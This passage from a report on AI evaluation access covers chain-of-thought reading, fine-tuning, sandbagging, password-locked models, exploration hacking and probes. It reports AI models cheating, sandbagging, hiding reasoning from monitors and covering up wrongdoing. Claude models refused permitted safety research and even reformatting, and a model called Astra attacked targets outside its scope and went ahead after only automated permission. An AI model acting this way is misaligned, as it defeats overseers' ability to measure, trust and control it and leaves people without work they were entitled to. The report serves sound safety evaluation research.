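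Charnock and colleagues also recommend chain-of-thought access to help testers tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it, since refusals aren't always obvious. In UK AISI's sabotage study, models working without a user had a tool to signal that they had finished. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often called it without attempting the task. An automated scorer could easily record this as a failed attempt.

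A model is unlikely to write out a plan to fail unless it has one, so a trace that describes sandbagging is strong evidence of it. A trace that describes an honest struggle is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because a model hiding that ability could write the same thing.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

The clearest account of an outside tester using a model's reasoning comes from METR, which is not a government body, so it isn't evidence that any government had the same access. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day the model was released.

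According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning from the test runs. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Besides the text, METR relied on an "assurance checklist" that it asked OpenAI to complete. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR drew partly on OpenAI's statements about the pressures that training had put on the model, and did so again with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

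Those pressures affect what an evaluator can conclude from the traces. If a developer penalised the model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, the model might have learned to cheat without mentioning it. An evaluator could not detect this from the traces, even after reading thousands of them, and so has to rely on what the developer says about the training.

Outsiders can't check the exact wording of OpenAI's assurances. Sato, answering questions about the report on METR's behalf, said METR had redacted details of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning, but that no redaction affected its conclusions.

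In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation of June 2026, METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning but doesn't say how much of the cheating it found that way. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

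METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### UK AISI's search for sabotage

METR was mainly measuring ability, while Souly and colleagues at UK AISI studied behaviour. They wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, for instance by writing poor training data or choosing a weak monitor.

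The team tested the three Claude models in the table and GPT-5. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users and the computer system, inside software that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, and whether the model worked alone. In some scenarios the research would change the tested model itself, for example by making it less inclined to preserve itself.

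An automated judge flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People read a subset of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had reasonably justified a second-best choice. The study found no confirmed sabotage, so the team had no real case to tune the judge on, and it is hard to know how much the judge would miss.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to work on research that would reduce a model's autonomy, or to take part in their own training. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help a team member reformat descriptions of the study's scenarios. With the raw reasoning text, the researchers could see Opus 4.5 consider refusing, decide that it was overthinking the matter, and carry on. Refusals weaken the main result, because a model that declines a task gives no evidence about whether it would have sabotaged that task.

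Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases with reasoning turned on, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5's rate was zero, but UK AISI couldn't read its reasoning, and GPT-5 writes little outside its reasoning while it uses tools. The zero is therefore very weak evidence about whether GPT-5 suspected a test.

The same gap affects the sabotage result. Subtle sabotage is hard to tell from an honest mistake, and for GPT-5 the team could see only the model's actions and visible replies. The finding of no confirmed sabotage is therefore stronger evidence for the Claude models than for GPT-5. Even for Claude, it covers only the scenarios UK AISI tried, and a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

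A follow-up by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tried to overcome part of this problem. It tested whether four newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview, would start sabotaging research, and also whether they would continue sabotage that was already under way.

### Astra's supply-chain attacks

OpenAI's system card explains how UK AISI set up its September 2026 simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra misbehaved. Astra had to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk.

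Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project, or first invented identities and made legitimate contributions to win the developers' trust. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

The raw reasoning helped to explain these attacks. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce such behaviour, Astra always considered what was in scope, but often went ahead anyway. Failing to notice the scope limits is therefore a poor explanation. Astra also often asked for permission, but in 27% of cases it proceeded after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated.

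In the same text, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. UK AISI couldn't determine whether Astra attacked only because it knew nobody would be harmed. If so, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network.

UK AISI still had good reason to take the attacks seriously. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, and then acted outside their instructions. AISI has also investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during testing. A model that writes "this is probably fake" may be right, mistaken or making an excuse.

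UK AISI also repeated its sabotage test on Astra. It found no sabotage of safety research and very few refusals. This is probably stronger evidence than the GPT-5 result because UK AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning.

### Does the text show the real cause?

All of this assumes that a model's written reasoning is related to why it acts. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A common test is to ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful.

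In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic researchers trained models on tasks with loopholes that gave a high score for illegitimate work. The models learned to exploit the loopholes, but in most cases almost never mentioned it in their reasoning. In UK AISI's July 2026 study of cheating, models rarely admitted to cheating and didn't flag it in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

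This is compatible with METR's success in catching GPT-5, because a reviewer can recognise cheating even if the model doesn't call it that. For example, the reasoning might describe searching for the file that contains the answers.

The misbehaviour that testers catch can be misleading evidence of how much a model's chain of thought reveals. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic found signs in the chain of thought for every deceptive action it discovered in Mythos 5. That is mildly reassuring, but if Anthropic found the deception partly by reading the chain of thought, it may have missed deception that left no signs there.

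*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test itself. It argues that leaving something out is different from being unfaithful, because nobody should expect a short written account to contain everything a network computes. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it helps a tester less, since the tester still can't read a motive that the text leaves out.

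A model that can change how it reasons on request might also be able to shape its reasoning to mislead testers. OpenAI measured this ability by giving models instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". In its reasoning, Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and dust in the air, then it gave the right answer.

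Astra also wrote less reasoning when told that its reasoning was monitored. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor could see only its reasoning. OpenAI didn't ask it to hide anything, but some of its successful attacks then contained no reasoning text. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack.

UK AISI's sabotage study suggests that models can notice more than they write. When the researchers showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from a test, the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use of Claude Code. On ordinary coding tasks they did little better than chance, with a best score of 62%. Opus 4.5 could recognise a sabotage test when asked, but mentioned the possibility in only about a sixth of cases. In the rest, it may not have been thinking about it, or it may have known and not written it down.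 Testers can't tell which from the text alone, though those who can read the model's internal activations might be able to.

### What unfaithful reasoning can still show

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a strong case for reading the chain of thought even when it is unfaithful. METR suggests treating it as a scratchpad for work the model can't do without writing it down, rather than as an account of how the model reached its answer. On this view, the text may omit something that influenced the answer, but if the problem is hard enough, it has to include the working.

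A reader made a related argument in reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. A model can use a hint or a simple loophole without writing anything, because doing so takes almost no thought. Planning how to deceive a developer over many steps is much harder, and the model would probably have to do at least some of that planning in writing.

OpenAI's tests of Astra support this for hard problems. OpenAI gave models a software task and asked them to secretly solve a maths problem at the same time, hiding the answer in their code. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved one without being detected. But OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, an advantage that a government tester might lack.

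The argument applies only to plans that are too hard for a model to make without written reasoning, and models are getting better at working without it. UK AISI measured models' time horizons on maths problems, at a 50% success rate, with no written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure, but even a much smaller gain would let models do more reasoning that testers never see.

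A model's written reasoning is least reliable when the model sandbags on a short question, because doing so takes very little planning. OpenAI told models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the reasoning caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular wrong answer was deliberate, and the monitor finds nothing suspicious in the text. If the monitor catches 99% of deliberate errors and raises no false alarms, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If it catches 11%, the chance falls only to 9%.

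Repeating tests can make up for some of this. With an 11% catch rate, a monitor would have about a 90% chance of flagging at least one of 20 independent deliberate errors, although real monitors also raise false alarms. On OpenAI's software tasks, however, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures, so more runs wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had told Astra to sandbag, so these results show that it can, but not how often it would choose to. Still, a tester trying to rule out a capability can't conclude from a clean trace that Astra was making an effort.

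## The right to fine-tune the model

When a model's written reasoning doesn't show whether it was making an effort, testers can try fine-tuning the model. This changes its weights to make good answers more likely, whatever had kept it from giving them.

### Kinds of fine-tuning access

In **supervised fine-tuning**, testers supply tasks with good answers, called demonstrations, and train the model to reproduce them. For a hacking puzzle, a demonstration could be the full list of commands that solved it.

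In **reinforcement learning**, testers supply tasks and a way to score attempts, but no answers. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. This works well for puzzles when software can check the results, but it is much harder to use for a laboratory protocol that someone would have to try out.

With a **custom objective**, testers also rewrite the loss function. For example, they could penalise changes in the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, to preserve its other skills as far as possible.

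Some developers already sell fine-tuning through an API. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, but they list *unfiltered* fine-tuning for evaluators. If an API screens training data for dangerous material, it will probably reject a biosecurity team's demonstrations. The team could still train the model on harmless biology, but if the model then failed a test, that would be weaker evidence that it can't help with weapons. If the API drops examples without telling the team, the result is even harder to interpret.

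### Why training can reach what prompts miss

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, even if nobody has found that prompt. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional French translator, but it could not include a French dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the skill.

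Training helps with capabilities that a model possesses but doesn't exhibit:

1. Prompting leaves the weights alone, so testers have to search for an input that makes the model use the skill. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all.
2. Training starts from the output instead. For each demonstration, it works out how a small change to each weight would affect the chance of producing that answer, then adjusts the weights to raise it.
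3. If the model already has the skill, a small adjustment may be enough to make it use the skill by default. Building the skill from nothing should take many more examples.
4. A large improvement after a few demonstrations therefore suggests that the skill was already there. If the model still fails after serious training, that is better evidence of inability than a failure after prompting.

Testers who can fine-tune the model no longer have to assume that it tried its best on their tests. They have to assume instead that their training would have overcome whatever held it back, and researchers can check that by experiment.

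### Password-locked models

Such an experiment needs a model known to have a hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could measure the hidden skill by supplying the password, then see how much of it they could recover without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

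The results depended on the quality of the demonstrations. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often fell well short of their own hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens conclusions from tests like the ones Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers from each round. This recovered most of the skill in programming but worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward.

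These locks may have been unusually easy to undo because the researchers added them to finished models. When they trained small models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still not much.

Later work supports the main result. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques and found fine-tuning methods generally the most effective on password-locked models, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning is still a benchmark for newer methods. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models by altering their internals, and reported that this matched fine-tuning.

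### UK AISI's auditing game

The researchers in those experiments knew which models were hiding a skill, but government testers wouldn't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic simulated the testers' position.

A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and on which tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours without training access, then 80 more with it.

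Without training the models, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was underperforming on purpose, and it imitated a real weaker model so well that its mistakes looked genuine.

With training access, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration of a given test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to train any model on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak underperformed, and wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration of the hacking test, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

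The study covered ten methods in all, some of which the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew the answers:

| Access | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms about benign models |
| Black-box | Trying many prompts | Improved some benign models more than Cedar |
| Black-box | Having the model write the user's messages | Unreliable |
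| White-box | Four methods that read or disturb the model's internals | Some useful signals, but also false alarms or unclear results |
| Training | One demonstration of the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but also improved some benign ones |
| Training | A demonstration of a different test | Worked on Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not on Oak |
| Training | Training the model not to refuse | No improvement in either sandbagging model |

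The last result matters for governments because they are known to have received helpful-only models. Training a model not to refuse brought its refusals close to zero but didn't stop it from sandbagging. A helpful-only model may therefore answer every question about pathogens and still give deliberately poor answers. Some earlier studies got improvements from this kind of training, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training examples much closer to the test questions.

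Oak's result suggests that a government team that can train a model only on narrow data, such as harmless programming tasks, may not unlock a hacking skill that the model withholds selectively.

The game had only one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model. The red team also directly trained them to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that decided for itself when to sandbag might leave more evidence in its reasoning or resist training better.

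### Does training teach the skill instead of revealing it?

If a model passes a test after training, it may have learned the skill from the training. In the auditing game, training on one demonstration improved Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, but the password improved it by only 13, so most of the gain can't have come from undoing the sandbagging the red team had put in. A small model that the researchers knew was benign also gained 10 points from training on a set of reasoning tasks.

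In tic-tac-toe, the clearest case, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the winning moves.

Fine-tuning is less likely to have taught the model everything it shows on a test if the test covers many separate facts. If training on one virology question raises a model's score from 30 to 70 out of 100, that question can't have supplied 40 new answers, though it might have taught the model what kind of answer the marker wanted. Testers can check for this by giving the same training to a model of known ability and comparing the gains. They can also look at how quickly the score rises, since a jump after a few examples suggests the model already had the skill, while a slow climb over thousands suggests it learned the skill during fine-tuning.

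Whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill or revealed one it was hiding matters a lot if testers want to claim that the model was sandbagging, but much less if they want to rule a capability out. If a model still fails after training that might have taught it the skill, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. The drawback is that testers may overestimate a harmless model's capabilities and delay its release unnecessarily.

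### Can a model resist the training?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, a weakness that supervised fine-tuning avoids. A common method has the model attempt each task several times and compares each score with the average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the training has nothing to reinforce.

With eight attempts per task, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 57% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. If it deliberately lowers its success rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 0.8%. Researchers call this tactic exploration hacking because the model avoids exploring the behaviour that training would reward.

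Jang and colleagues showed that a model can resist fine-tuning meant to improve its performance. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write faulty code when it saw signs of a safety evaluation, which cut the share of test cases it passed from about 65% to about 20%. Reinforcement learning barely improved the version most strongly trained to do this. In a biology experiment, the model got worse during reinforcement learning, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

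Supervised fine-tuning undid the resistance in both experiments. In biology, ten training steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. In programming, about 100 steps on quality-filtered demonstrations from a smaller model restored full performance. The second result is more useful to testers, because they may not have a trustworthy model as strong as the one they are testing.

Jang and colleagues had to train their model to resist. They also tested 12 leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on virology questions. They left files for the models to find that described a training process. An AI judge classified about 18% to 23% of the responses as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files explained. Many models reasoned about the training without underperforming. The researchers concluded that current models didn't do this spontaneously, but newer models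 have since replaced the ones they tested.

A harder problem is getting good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. This is no longer a remote concern in hacking. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Mythos Preview outperforms all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

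Combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning may help. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that the combination could reliably draw out hidden skills, even when the supervisor was too weak to fully check the answers. This is plausibly because imperfect demonstrations get the model to start trying, which gives reinforcement learning some good attempts to reward. But the tasks were short, and The Decoder reports that the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use.

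Finke and colleagues argue that test models whose hidden information is easy to extract are weak evidence of whether the same methods would work on more capable models. They trained a model not to disclose software flaws that its overseer was unlikely to find. It resisted prompting and training on unrelated material better than earlier test models did. They don't claim that it would resist every method, but the result is a reason not to treat a failed training run as proof that a model lacks a skill.

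### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

The best-documented use of fine-tuning to judge a real release is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. Anyone who downloaded the models could retrain them, so testing only the released versions would have missed an obvious risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

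The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

In biology, the training greatly raised scores on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer any of them. The retrained version scored above the approximate expert score of 20%, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Overall, it did slightly worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger threshold.

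Training on 264 hacking puzzles improved the model's performance on harder ones only slightly, within the margin of error. The model failed on all five simulated networks unless it got hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or abandoning promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI attributes most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding web browsing. A government team with a helpful-only version and a good browsing tool might therefore have found much of the same ability without training the model. This evidence comes from only one model, though. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before these experiments and had no reason to think it was sandbagging.

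OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what was possible, because their training data was fairly limited and their agent software was simple. OpenAI can't recall the weights, so attackers can keep trying as better data and methods appear.

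### What a review can replace

OpenAI asked outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it. OpenAI says few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. Many government teams would lack these too.

METR, one of the reviewers, received a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had gone through the same kind of training (METR, 2025). OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI fully implemented five of these and partly addressed the other.

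The review led OpenAI to add training data that more closely resembled the protocol test and to publish results that helped separate refusals from inability. Reviewers can find problems like these by reading, without a large computing budget.

Reviewers can't easily find problems that the documents don't show. If a coding error had weakened the training, for example, METR might not have noticed. It also couldn't try its own training data, which would be a serious limitation for a government with classified knowledge of weapons or software flaws.

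METR also didn't learn what score would have counted as dangerous. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

A government could get more than a review without running the training itself if the developer fine-tuned the model and government testers then ran their own private tests on it. SecureBio and OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss when they jointly ran four of SecureBio's biology test sets on the fine-tuned model. The government would still have to trust the developer to train the model properly, though it could partly check this by supplying some training demonstrations for a harmless task and seeing whether the model improved as expected.

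### Have governments fine-tuned unreleased closed models?

It isn't clear whether government testers have been allowed to fine-tune the models they test. UK AISI asked for this ability in a 2024 post, and its researchers showed in the auditing game that they know how to use it, though the models in that game were open-weight.

Neither NIST's May 2026 announcement nor OpenAI's description of the access it gave outside testers of GPT-5 mentions fine-tuning. This doesn't rule out fine-tuning, because NIST gives very little detail and OpenAI's description is mainly about private organisations. Charnock and colleagues say more generally that outside evaluators are often limited to black-box access.

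### Why it matters if most misusers can't fine-tune

Most people who want to misuse a closed model can only send it prompts. If a dangerous skill appears only after training on thousands of expert examples, an amateur with a chat window won't get it. Testers should therefore report the model's scores both before and after training.

Testers still need fine-tuning access even if the public can't fine-tune the model, because they also use it to check whether the model was trying its best on the tests. If a few demonstrations unlock a skill, an ordinary user might happen to find a prompt that does the same. A sandbagging model might also use the skill for its own purposes after testing.

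Some customers can fine-tune closed models too. If the developer plans to sell that service, testers need to know what a customer could do with it while the developer's data filters are in place. They can then compare the result with that of unfiltered training to see how much the filters prevent.

A state that stole a closed model's weights could also train the model on any data it liked, with no filters and no risk of being banned. A developer would therefore need good evidence that its weights are secure before dismissing results from a fine-tuned version of its closed model, and tests of the model can't provide that evidence.

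## Probabilities, internals and weights

Testers who fine-tune a model through an API change its weights but still see only the text it writes. Developers can also give testers access to the model's output probabilities, its internal activations or the weights themselves. This deeper access is most useful for studying behaviour that is too rare to appear in ordinary tests or that can't be detected from the model's text.

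### The numbers behind an answer

Suppose a model is answering a multiple-choice question about growing a virus, and is about to write A, B or C. Its computation ends with a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Say the logits are 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and the other tokens score too low to matter. The software turns them into probabilities like this:

probability of A = e^5 / (e^5 + e^3 + e^1) ≈ 0.87

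B gets about 0.12 and C about 0.02. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the result, so A's is about −0.14.

If the right answer is B, a tester who can see **log-probabilities** learns from one query that the model gives it a 12% chance.

Full **logits** give testers a little more information. An API may report log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and its settings may prevent the model from ever choosing an unlikely one. Logits cover every token, so they also show how close the model came to writing something that would never appear in its output.

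**Activations** are the intermediate numbers a model computes before it produces the logits. Testers can record them while the model reads statements known to be true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two. They can then run the probe while the model answers questions about weapons. Charnock and colleagues give "lying" and "honesty" as examples of what testers might look for. Testers can also change the activations. For example, they can suppress the pattern associated with refusals to find out whether the model has information it refuses to give.

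**Gradients** measure how much more or less likely a chosen output would become if each number in the computation changed slightly. Training uses them to adjust the weights. Testers can also use them to search for jailbreaks, because they indicate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. Without gradients, testers have to search by trial and error.

Someone who has the **weights** can compute all of these. They can also retrain or edit the model, run it as often as their hardware allows, and keep a copy that nobody else can change.

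### Behaviour too rare to sample

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and testers want to know how often it would write a specific command that deletes the backups. They give the model a description of the situation followed by the command. In a single pass, the model computes the log-probability of each token in the command, given everything before it. The testers add the log-probabilities and get −13.8.

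The probability of the whole command is e^−13.8, or about one in a million. The testers would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If customers' agents face that situation ten million times a day, they will delete the backups about ten times a day.

But this is the probability of one exact text, which can be very different from the probability of the harm. If the model gives each token in an ordinary 20-token sentence a 50% chance, the log-probability of the sentence is 20 × −0.69, or about −13.9, so it too has a probability of about one in a million. The model may still express the same idea all the time in other words.

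The same is true of a recipe for a poison. If the model could word it in 100,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million, it would give the recipe 10% of the time. Testers can add up the probabilities of the wordings they think of, but the total is only a lower bound. To rule out the harm, they would have to cover every wording of every recipe that works.

The method is therefore best for short, fixed outputs, such as a letter, a "yes" or a specific command. Even for these, it is harder to use with reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model writes first. Testers can sample 1,000 pieces of reasoning, compute the answer's probability after each, and take the average. But if only one piece of reasoning in 100,000 contains a plan to delete the backups, and the model always carries out such a plan, the testers have only about a 1%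 chance of including one in their sample.

The result also applies to only one prompt. A model could have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20 possible triggers of four tokens. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about three million years. Log-probabilities don't help much, because testers would still need to know which prompt to use.

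### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that access to weights, activations and gradients would let auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. At the time, most outside audits of leading models relied on queries and replies. The paper also called for access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, and said auditors should disclose what access they had. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, cite it for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors.

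Part of this argument has weakened since 2024. Government testers now sometimes get helpful-only models and raw reasoning, both of which count as black-box access. These remove some of the main obstacles to measuring a capability, but they help much less with finding a backdoor.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the benefits of deeper access in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tried to recover dangerous knowledge from models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove it. They used five attacks that changed only the prompt and six tampering attacks, which changed the activations or the weights.

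Fine-tuning reversed state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. A tester who had only asked the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The success of tampering attacks also helped predict how well prompt attacks would work, including ones the researchers had held back from the analysis. The predictions were conservative, in that they tended to overstate the prompt attacks' success. This is useful to testers who have a week and can't try every prompt, because if even tampering fails to bring out a skill, an ordinary user probably won't find a prompt that does.

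As with fine-tuning, a successful tampering attack may overstate what users of a closed model can do. This matters less when testers are trying to rule a capability out. A more serious limitation is that the experiments used open-weight models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the relationship between the two kinds of attack might not hold for larger models.

In later work, changing a model's internals looks more useful for recovering hidden skills. For example, Le and colleagues' method matched fine-tuning on password-locked models, but researchers had added those locks themselves.

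### What Anthropic looked for inside Mythos Preview

Developers can examine the internals of their own models whenever they like. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview has a long section on such work. Anthropic monitored the model's activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning, when software or another model grades each attempt. The card discusses "unverbalized grader awareness" in the training transcripts, meaning the model's internal activity reflected that its work would be graded, although the model didn't write this down.

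The card also analyses cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. In one, it hid that it had worked around a limit on its permissions, and in another, that it had seen the correct answer.

Government testers also grade models, so a model could adjust its answers to suit them without any sign of this in its raw chain of thought.

Anthropic also measured unspoken awareness of being tested, and tried inhibiting the internal representations associated with it. An experiment of this kind can help to answer a question that UK AISI has run into several times, which is whether a model behaves well only because it knows it is in a test:

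1. Run the test normally and count how often the model misbehaves.
2. Find a pattern in the activations that appears when the model recognises a test.
3. Suppress that pattern and run the same test again.
4. Suppress an unrelated pattern by the same amount, to check that the change isn't just the result of disturbing the model.

If misbehaviour rises in step 3 but not in step 4, the model's good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because recognition may not have mattered or the researchers may have suppressed only part of it.

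Probes can also pick up the wrong thing. One that seems to detect awareness of a test might respond to any mention of exams or software tests. False alarms become a big problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain unspoken awareness, and a probe catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 180 transcripts correctly and 490 wrongly, so only about 27% of its flags will be right. That is accurate enough to help staff decide which transcripts to read, but not to show that a particular model was hiding something. False alarms were also a problem for white-box methods in UK AISI's sandbagging game.

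The Mythos Preview work is a good reason to distrust a clean chain of thought, but tools with these weaknesses can't certify a model as honest. The evidence also comes only from the developer. The Mythos Preview card's general description of outside testing lists government organisations among the groups that tested the model for risks including cyberattacks and loss of control, but it doesn't mention access to activations. An institute with only the model's text could not have repeated Anthropic's analysis.

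### Open-weight models reverse the problem

With an open-weight model, a government can download the weights and study everything described above without asking the developer. But anyone else can too, including people who want to remove the model's refusals, so tests of the released model are less informative about misuse than they would be for a closed model.

CAISI has been testing Chinese open-weight models since at least 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the center ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's API. With public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. NIST also reported that agents based on the most secure of the three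 were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

A government that runs a model itself knows exactly which weights it is testing, and no outside filter affects the results. It can also use secret test questions without sending them to the developer. This was probably useful when CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it was about eight months behind.

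The public accounts of four evaluations in 2026 show how far governments went beyond running the models:

| Model | Tester | How the testers ran it | Changes to weights or internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | On cloud GPUs, with the developer's recommended settings | None described |
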